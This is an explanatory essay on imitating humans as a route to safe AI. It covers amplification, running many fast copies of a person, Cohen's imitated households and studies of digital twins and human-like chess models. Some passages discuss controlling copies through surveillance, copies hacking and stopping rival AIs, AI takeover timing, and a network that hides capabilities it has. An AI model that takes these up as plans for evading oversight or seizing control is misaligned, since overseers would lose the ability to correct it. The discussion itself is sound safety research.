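In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to the distillation step. He accepted that imitation can capture what a person knows at one moment, but doubted that it can capture how the person learns over weeks and months. If it can't, replacing a person with an imitation is "a giant and unrecoverable step backwards in capabilities", however good the imitation is at first.

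Byrnes illustrated this with AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. Suppose AlphaZero trains until its rating is 2500, about grandmaster level, and a second network learns from a complete record of how AlphaZero played at each stage. Developers then freeze the second network's parameters and prompt it to continue the pattern of improvement. Byrnes felt strongly that it could not reach a rating of 3500, which AlphaZero reaches with more training. Copying AlphaZero's play at one stage is easy, but the second network would have to reproduce the effects of millions of further games and parameter adjustments without adjusting its own parameters.

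Byrnes was replying to a proposal to use imitation for safe AI. Its author answered that people learn, so a sufficiently good imitation of a person should learn too. The author agreed that existing methods weren't good enough, but expected better ones to let an imitator keep changing as a person would. Gwern Branwen suggested that a language model could write out possible moves and positions as text, improve its estimates by looking ahead, and then train on the improved estimates.

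Byrnes didn't particularly dispute that this could work, but pointed out that the model would then learn from something other than a person. If a Pac-Man program learns from players who are kind to the ghosts, and developers then let it keep improving its score, it will soon stop being kind. The proposal's author replied that the whole system could still train only to match people, including how people change as they learn.

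Byrnes restated the objection in March 2026 in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today. It can also imitate him after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, because its training data includes people who know the subject. Byrnes argued that it can't imitate the learning during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone who spends years building a field that isn't in the data.

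One commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself and read them later, so it doesn't have to do all its learning in a single step. Byrnes gave the example of a model whose training data contains no linear algebra. If it were given a textbook, it wouldn't understand a sentence about eigenvectors because it doesn't yet understand matrices. Its own notes would be just as obscure, because the network that reads them hasn't changed. The commenter thought a model might learn to write explanations suited to its own abilities, and doubted that automating AI research would require learning a whole new field this way.

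The objection is strongest against a frozen imitator that has to work alone for a long time. In amplification, each round of distillation changes the network, so the imitator isn't frozen for long. If the group works out some linear algebra in one round, the next assistant trains on the group's answers and can start from there. AlphaZero raises its chess rating from 2500 to 3500 by repeating a similar loop, using the rules of chess to determine who won.

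Distillation can pass on only what the group has already worked out. If the first useful idea in a new field takes a person three months to form, a group of one-day imitations may never produce it, and the next assistant will have nothing new to copy. Yudkowsky's example of workers who never get beyond algebra raises the same difficulty. To answer both objections, Christiano would have to argue that the three months can be divided into days, with each worker leaving something the next can understand within a day.

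## Many fast copies of an imitated human as a source of useful work

Amplification is meant to make each new imitator more capable than the last. Developers could instead keep the imitator at the level of the person it copies and get more work done by running as many copies as their computers allow, each perhaps working much faster than the person.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of the lead scientist in the Parkinson's example for a month, each at ten times human speed. That is 1,000 × 10 × 1/12, or 833 person-years of calendar time. But copies don't need sleep or weekends. If each one always behaves like the scientist on a rested morning, it can work all 730 hours of the month. Together the copies would do 7.3 million human hours of work, or about 4,000 working years at 1,800 hours per year.

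Some work can be divided almost perfectly among the copies. The group can read 100,000 papers, at an hour each, in ten hours, because no copy has to wait for another. Checking a large program for bugs is similar. But a clinical trial that follows patients for two years still takes two years, regardless of the number of copies.

Many projects fall in between. Suppose one would take a single person 1,000 working years, and 1% of it is a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Speed shortens that chain, but extra copies don't:

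| | 1,000 copies at ten times human speed | 10,000 copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per month | 7.3 million | 7.3 million |
| Time for the part that divides | 1 week | 1 week |
| Time for the chain | 2.5 months | 25 months |

Extra copies also help with problems that depend on luck. If the scientist has a 1% chance of thinking of the right idea on any given day, at least one of 1,000 copies will almost certainly think of it in a day's work. But all 1,000 may fail if the idea depends on chemistry the scientist never learned.

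### From scanned brains to recorded behaviour

The idea of copying workers is older than the mimicry proposals. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described how scientists might build an emulation from a detailed scan of a particular brain. They thought the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense, citing work by the economist Robin Hanson from as early as 1994. Hanson's later book *The Age of Em* describes an economy in which most emulated workers are much faster than humans, employers usually copy whole teams together, and most copies exist only for one short task.

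Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished emulation, which reproduces a system's internal workings, from simulation, which reproduces only the outward results. Mimicry is simulation in this sense. It doesn't need the brain scan that emulation would, which participants at their 2007 workshop thought would have to resolve details of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. But an accurate emulation should also react as the person would in situations new to that person, whereas an imitator trained on behaviour has to extrapolate from its training data.

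Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) used a simulated person to define a goal for an AI. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying how an AI should work out what is valuable instead of telling it directly. In Christiano's version, the simulated person thinks in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and the AI adopts whatever values the person eventually settles on. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes this as centuries of reflection.

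Christiano didn't consider this adequate, but believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. One way to specify the person was as the simplest model that fitted their recorded inputs and outputs, which resembles mimicry. However, the simulated person did no ordinary work. The plan still relied on another system to maximize a goal defined by the simulated person's conclusions.

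In 2016, *The AI That Pretends To Be Human* proposed getting better answers by having an AI imitate a human who had extra time. The AI would produce what a human would have come up with given a year, or control a robot like someone who had practised for a very long time. It added that even if nobody could solve a problem in a year, the output could still show how to make progress.

Training such an imitator directly would take a great deal of human labour, since collecting 1,000 examples of a year's work takes 1,000 person-years. Developers could record shorter periods and have the imitator continue from its own earlier output, but its year-long behaviour would then be extrapolated from those periods.

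### Cohen's households at a computer

Michael Cohen gave the fullest later version of the idea in a 2019 LessWrong proposal to imitate households of people who take turns at a computer. Whatever the people type counts as an action, and everything they see between actions, including text, images and videos, counts as an observation. The imitator learns how likely each action is, given what came before. In the simplest version, developers train it until they are satisfied, freeze it and run many copies.

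One imitator can learn from many households if developers label each observation with the household's number. To get a copy of household 2, an operator puts "[2]" in front of the input. The other households' records still help the imitator learn how people behave in general.

Cohen suggested that the copies could, among other things, write code, make money, monitor computers and people, hack, and manage other copies. Managers could move computing power between projects and reorganize how copies communicate. Cohen thought this flexibility might make the scheme better than HCH's fixed tree.

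The copies were meant to stop anyone from building an unfriendly superhuman AI, assuming one didn't arrive first. Cohen was fairly sure that 7 billion copies would be enough, since each could watch one person, but thought 1,000 might suffice, or even ten if they could earn money to pay for more. Another commenter suggested copying AI safety researchers and having them solve the remaining problems, which would use the same working hours without policing the world.

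In the version that keeps the real household on call, the imitator has to estimate how much it would learn from the humans' next choice. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight it gives to model *i* of the household, Pᵢ that model's prediction, and Q the weighted average of all the predictions. The expected information gain is

Σ *w*ᵢ · D(Pᵢ‖Q).

If this exceeds a threshold ε, the humans choose the action and the imitator learns from it. Otherwise, the imitator draws an action from Q. No term in the sum can be negative, so when the total is below ε, the correct model's term is too. If the correct model has weight *w*, it follows that

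D(human‖imitator) < ε/*w*.

With ε = 0.001 bits and *w* = 0.1, the mismatch on that action is less than 0.01 bits. Plausible models tend to disagree in an unfamiliar situation, which raises the expected information gain and brings in the humans.

Wei Dai pointed out that the imitator might contradict itself if it drew a new model for every action. The weather outside might be good in one model and bad in the next, so the imitator could give different answers if asked about it twice. Cohen's partial fix was to keep using the same model until a human next acted.

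Memory was harder to fix. A copy running at ten times human speed reads far more than the household can, so a person called in may have time to review only the last hundred or so actions. Because the imitator learns from what such people do, Dai concluded that even a perfect imitation would program like someone who has amnesia between actions but can reread earlier work and leave notes. Cohen agreed, but noted that a single action could be a large piece of a program. Cohen also withdrew an earlier suggestion that copies could learn new skills from a textbook.

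Speed also increases the demand for human help. Suppose 1,000 copies each take ten actions a minute, and one action in 1,000 needs a person's help. If each of the resulting ten requests a minute takes ten minutes to answer, 100 people have to be working at all times. Requests should become rarer as the imitator learns, but new kinds of work would increase them again.

### Whether the safety argument survives the change of scale

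A thousand copies of one person, working at ten times normal speed, would have far more power than that person, so whether they were safe to use would depend mainly on that person's motives.

Copies of one person also share that person's errors. If a chemist is wrong about what makes a compound toxic, all 1,000 copies may make the same mistake, and their agreement could make the answer look reliable.

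Day-long records are weak evidence of how a copy will behave over a year. Suppose a copy has a 0.1% chance each day of a breakdown that permanently changes how it behaves. Developers who test 500 separate days have a 61% chance of never seeing one, yet about 31% of copies that run for a year will break down. The risk may also grow the longer a copy runs, and testing separate days would not reveal that, however many were tested. *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* raises the possibility that long-running emulations could stagnate morally, go "subtly insane" in unprecedented circumstances, or gradually become people with different values.

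Operators could restart every copy from the same rested state each evening, as with the short-lived workers in *The Age of Em*. This would keep the copies' situations closer to those in the recordings. But each new copy would have only the notes of earlier copies to work from, so the method suits work that can be split into day-long pieces. It would make the chain of reasoning in the earlier example much harder.

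Imitated humans may be particularly ill-suited to philosophy. Dai told Cohen there were difficulties with using them to speed up philosophical progress. Copies that write software can run it to see whether it works, but copies that spend centuries considering what is valuable have no comparable test. They might correct the original person's mistakes or only become more confident in them. Christiano's 2012 plan depended on this kind of reflection.

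Cohen replied to worries about rebellion that operators who controlled every copy's rewards and information, and could watch everything it did, would have "a dictator's dream". Cohen thought real people could keep control of even 7 billion copies, and saw governing many agents of human ability as more like an old political problem than the usual problem of aligning a superhuman AI. Cohen admitted that the copies might experience being imprisoned, but hoped that carefully designing the training data could prevent this.

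Dai didn't think history offered a very robust solution to the political problem, and doubted the copies could establish a stable world order without starting a war their owners might lose. Cohen guessed that a few dozen people could work out the details in a year. Dai was sceptical, but equally sceptical of other approaches to alignment, and thought this one might deserve a place among them.

Cohen's controls make the most sense if the copies are like people. Rewards and surveillance control employees partly because employees get tired, disagree and find it hard to organize in secret. A thousand copies of one person may agree on a plan without discussing it, since each can predict what the others will think.

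### How closely models can copy a particular person

One demanding test is Sandberg and Bostrom's personalized Turing test, which a copy would pass if people who know the original person couldn't tell the copy's responses from that person's. Most recent studies set an easier task, predicting how a person will answer survey questions.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each person's full transcript and told it to imitate that person. The simulations chose the same answer as the person on 68.9% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and behaviour. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they repeated only 81.3% of their answers, so the simulations matched the original answers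 85% as often as the participants did.

In a later version of the study, Park and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and also gave it participants' answers to other survey questions:

| Source of the predictions | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Open model fine-tuned on participants' answers | 75.2% |
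| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The newer model barely improved the interview result, although the two versions may have scored answers slightly differently. More information about each person helped, as did training on participants' answers. Removing 80% of each transcript had surprisingly little effect, reducing accuracy only to 67.1%. The interviews directly answered about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten.

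The simulations did much worse at predicting what people do with money. In five games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, Claude's predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. Interviews and surveys didn't improve the predictions. The simulations also favored the highest-earning choices more than people did, which is a worrying error in a copy that is supposed to be safe because it shares a person's restraint.

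In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of people's behaviour in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that the resulting model appears to predict some participants' decisions well, but raises theoretical concerns about treating it as a candidate unified theory of the mind. This matters for mimicry too, because a model can match people's choices in familiar experiments without working as they do, and then choose differently in unfamiliar situations.

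Digital twins, models built to answer as a specific person would, have had mixed results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a dataset of answers from 2,058 Americans to hundreds of questions about personality, reasoning and economic choices. Twins made from it were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered again.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave those twins a harder test. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. On their measure, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. A model given only demographic facts about the person scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

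The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone. Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations, but they calculated them across the questions each person answered. A model can do well on that measure by giving popular answers. Peng and colleagues instead compared different people's answers to the same question, which tests whether a twin captures what distinguishes its person from others.

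In their later version, Park and colleagues checked whether their simulations had the same weakness. Simulations based on demographic facts matched a generic simulation 75% of the time and the person they simulated only 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. Detailed information can therefore make a copy less generic and more like the person, at least for survey questions close to what the person has already discussed.

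Peng and colleagues also found that the twins' average answer was about 0.35 standard deviations away from the people's average. They calculated that this was roughly as accurate as asking ten people chosen at random. Adding more twins wouldn't remove the error, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did. In the later study by Park and colleagues, the spread of answers was 70% of the human spread with demographic facts alone and 87% with interviews and surveys. A company that copied 1,000 different people to avoid shared mistakes would therefore get less varied answers than the people themselves would give.

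## Whether imitating a person costs more than doing the task directly

Christiano thought the most important problem with imitation was that machines do tasks in inhuman ways, so training a machine to imitate a person may be harder than training it to do the task. This matters because a company can run a thousand copies of a scientist only if it can afford to make the first one. The block-stacking robot could never match the person, but the problem would remain even for a machine that eventually could.

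Taylor and colleagues had the same doubt about imitating a topologist who answers mathematical questions or an engineer who designs jet engines. An imitator might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering. Suppose ten alloys would work equally well in a turbine blade, and the engineer always picks the one from a previous job. A system that designs engines can choose any of the ten, but an imitator has to predict the engineer's choice. If it knows everything about alloys and nothing about the engineer, it gives that choice a probability of 1/10 and loses 3.3 bits under retrodiction. To avoid this loss, it has to learn about the engineer's career, which doesn't improve the engine.

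Cost affects safety because developers compete. If an imitator costs $20 million and a maximizer costs $1 million, some companies will use the maximizer, and the imitator won't protect anyone from it. Taylor and colleagues warned that "large gaps" could open between what people can achieve safely and what they can achieve efficiently. A safer design must therefore also be competitive, performing about as well as an unsafe one for about the same cost.

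In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano wrote that researchers were already working on this problem and that he didn't expect it to become radically harder as AI systems improved.

### Dai and Cohen on which would come first

In 2019 Wei Dai and Michael Cohen argued at length about how much computing power and data Cohen's imitated households would need. Dai argued that, of all the programs training might produce, far fewer imitate people accurately enough to be safe than have human-level ability of some kind. Finding an accurate imitator should therefore take more computing power, and it also requires records of particular people, which are expensive to collect. Cohen replied that the two seemed about equally hard, because a reinforcement learner has to model a world that contains people, while an imitator has to model people who have their own model of the world. He added that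 the reinforcement learner also has to spend time planning.

Dai answered that developers would probably use a crude method, such as gradient descent with a huge amount of data, to produce a much more efficient learner. That learner could work out what it needed to know about people by itself. An imitator would have to learn about people through the crude method, which would take far more records of them. Cohen objected that Dai was comparing a general learner with a specialized predictor. Cohen argued that if a crude method can produce an efficient general learner, it can also produce an efficient general predictor, which could then learn to imitate a household.

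Later chess research supports Cohen on this point. According to *Matilda* (2026), adapting a general model of human chess players to one individual took at least 5,000 of that person's games. A model adapted with about 1,000 games often predicted the person less well than the general model did. A newer method, Maia4All, starts from what it has learned about prototype players and needs only about 20 games.

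Dai also asked how an imitator would avoid wasting effort on irrelevant quirks, such as a person's typical slips or a picture that brings back a memory. A system with a goal learns only as much about people as the goal requires, but an imitator is scored on how well it matches everything a person does. Dai suggested that this was why reinforcement learners had reached human level in multiplayer video games before imitators had. Cohen replied that those programs assume their opponents play roughly as they do, which gives them a model of other players with almost no extra effort. That assumption wouldn't work in most of the real world. Cohen expected an imitator's remaining errors to be mostly about quirks, since the task explains most of what people do at work, and he thought such errors were harmless.

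Cohen added that an imitator has to predict people's behavior only in situations they actually face, while a reinforcement learner also has to predict how they would respond to plans it considers and rejects.

Dai and Cohen then discussed whether a dangerous AI would come before a human imitator. Dai pointed out that many jobs don't require an accurate model of people, and that killing everyone might not either. Cohen agreed that reinforcement learning needs much less data for chess and somewhat less for driving. But he thought an AI that wanted to take over the world would have to understand how people reason strategically and what makes them suspicious. An imitator needs to model the same "smart part of the human", so Cohen didn't expect the dangerous AI to come first.

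Dai granted this for the sake of argument, but said that a safe imitator would also need an accurate model of human values, while a dangerous agent would only need to know that people were likely to oppose it. Cohen thought an imitator could be moderately wrong about values and still be safe, because only an extremely inaccurate one would be indifferent to human life.

In Cohen's argument about timing, *h* is the number of training steps that an imitator or a reinforcement learner needs to predict people well, and *d* is the number of extra steps the reinforcement learner needs before it can take over the world. The imitator is ready after about *h* steps, and the reinforcement learner is dangerous after about *h* + *d*. If careful developers have *f* times as much computing power as reckless ones, the reckless developers take *f*(1 + *d*/*h*) times as long to train the dangerous reinforcement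 learner as the careful ones take to train the imitator. With *h* = 100, *d* = 10 and *f* = 2, they take 2.2 times as long.

The careful developers would have to use that lead to run enough copies to stop everyone else. Dai finally objected that reckless developers could make money much earlier by selling systems for jobs that don't require modelling people, then spend it on more computers. Cohen called this a good point. The objection undermines the calculation, because *f* could fall below 1 before the imitator is ready.

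### Learning Go with and without people

The Go program AlphaGo Zero provides a fairly direct test, because its developers trained the same kind of network on human games for comparison. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), tested how often each network's first choice matched a professional player's move:

| Training | Professional moves predicted |
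|---|---|
| Amateurs' games, 3 days | 54.3% |
| Games against itself, 3 days | 49.0% |
| Games against itself, 40 days (larger network) | 51.3% |

The self-taught program predicted human moves less accurately than the human-trained one but beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. A larger version of the self-taught program won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

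AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from people. Ladders, which are capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, are among the first things people learn, but the program learned them only late in training. It eventually favored some previously unknown corner sequences. A program trained to imitate human players would have been penalized for playing them.

These results support Christiano's view that a machine can do a task very well without doing it the way people do. They don't show that imitation was harder to train. The human-trained network played better at first, and Silver and colleagues report that self-play needed "just a few more hours" of training. The first self-taught version played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulated continuations for each move. That comes to 1.6 trillion simulations at about 200 moves per game, whereas the human games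 already existed. Training a decent player by imitation took less computation, but the imitating network stopped improving much sooner.

Go was also an easy case for learning without people, because its rules determine who has won. DeepMind (2017) wrote that for some problems human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable". For many other problems, such as writing a good research plan, no score is available.

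### Chess programs that play like people

Weakening a superhuman program does not necessarily make it more human, so imitating a person is not simply an easier version of doing the task well. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested this on games from Lichess, a chess website where the average rating was 1525. Limiting how far ahead the chess engine Stockfish could look produced 15 versions of different strengths. The weakened versions made different mistakes from the ones people make, and the strongest versions were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones.

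Researchers trained a chess program, Maia, to predict human moves. It had nine networks, one for each band of ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each was most accurate for players near its own band. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that each network learned from about 12 million games. For players rated around 1100, Maia predicted over 50% of moves, while the engine Stockfish predicted about 35%. The difference was smaller for stronger players, who more often choose the moves an engine would.

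*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings into account, trained on 169 million games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then used a single network design for two purposes. They trained one version, Maia-3, to predict people and another to play as well as possible. On moves from fast online games, Maia-3 was the most accurate predictor of people so far:

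| Program | Human moves predicted | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the nearest rating band | 51.6% | 92 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |

Different people play different moves in the same position, so even a perfect predictor would score well below 100%. The best move in chess depends only on the current position and a few details, such as whether castling is still allowed. But the predictor became substantially more accurate when it was also given the seven previous positions, because people form plans and reveal weaknesses. It needed information about the players that would not help find the best move, much as an imitator of the engineer would need to know about the previous job.

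The version built for strength improved the chess engine Leela by over 100 rating points and helped it beat Stockfish in several tournaments. It also learned by imitation, but from games that an earlier Leela program had played against itself using search. Monroe and colleagues note that generating such games takes by far the most computation of any part of AlphaZero's method, which they avoided by using existing games. They also found that the strength of the player being copied mattered far more than the type of network it used. The same training method can therefore produce a human-like or a superhuman player, depending on which player it copies. This is encouraging for amplification, which has an imitator copy a person with assistants.

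### Copies that outplay the people they copied

Even without assistants, an imitator can sometimes outperform the people it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next move in human chess games. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two played at about 1500 when the researchers lowered the temperature almost to zero, which made the models nearly always choose the most probable move. The third didn't surpass the players it learned from.

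A model that predicts *k* players perfectly gives each move *y* in position *x* their average probability,

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x).

If the model draws its moves from this average, its expected score is the average of the players' scores, which can't exceed the best player's. At a low temperature, it favors the most probable move, which in effect takes a vote among the players. Suppose each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise chooses at random among six worse moves, each with a probability of 10%. A model that draws from the average plays the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most probable move plays it every time.

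This works only when people make different mistakes. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, the low-temperature model falls into it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the third model's failure. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in that way. Their data on common positions support this, because moves varied less in the games that included stronger players.

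Lowering the temperature of the model trained on players rated up to 1000 raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by much more in a few positions. Maia may have benefited from the same effect, since the version trained on players rated around 1100 later had a Lichess rating of 1487.

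Imitation can therefore exceed human level, but this way of doing so is limited. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two ways a model can surpass its sources. It can use each specialist's knowledge in that specialist's own field, or combine knowledge from several specialists. The paper doesn't cover the discovery of new skills, such as AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences.

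A low-temperature model is also no longer a faithful copy, because it can lose the person's useful caution along with their random mistakes. If a person approves 90% of requests and refuses the rest, the model approves every request, including the ones the person would have refused after noticing something odd.

An imitator can also represent information that its behaviour doesn't reveal. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate regardless of the rating of the player being imitated, so the network still represented these concepts when it was playing badly.

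Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the network's final layer, which has 8.2% of its parameters. When imitating the weakest players, the network now found the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. This shows that a little further training can make a convincing copy of a beginner much more capable. It doesn't show that the network could surpass the best people it had copied, because it already played these moves at its highest rating setting.

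### Text prediction followed by rewards

Imitation turned out to be a cheap way to give language models broad ability, because people had already written about almost every subject and developers didn't have to pay them for demonstrations. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which introduced Allie, calls it "somewhat remarkable" that GPT-3.5 can play chess, since nobody intended it to. GPT-3.5 predicted human moves better than Maia-2, though it had about 7,600 times as many parameters and, unlike Maia-2, was given the earlier moves.

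This partly matches the general predictor Cohen expected, which would already know a lot about people. But it learned from a huge number of people, and Dai's concern about expensive data still applies to faithfully copying one person, whose private reasoning and everyday decisions are mostly not on the internet.

Since 2024 the leading laboratories have added large-scale reinforcement learning, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can often check the answer. The first AlphaGo was trained in the same order, learning to predict expert moves before reinforcement learning improved its play.

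Nainani and colleagues compared two small Gemma models, which gives a rough idea of what further training adds. The model trained only to predict text already solved most of the programming problems that the fully trained one could, so further training mainly made an existing ability more reliable. However, the further training wasn't only reward training, and the result is weak evidence about the largest models, whose developers use far more reward training.

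Developers could therefore both imitate people and train directly on tasks. They started with imitation because it was cheap, then added rewards because this produced better systems. A company that stopped after imitation, to keep the safety argument for systems that only copy people, would have to compete with companies that went on to add rewards.
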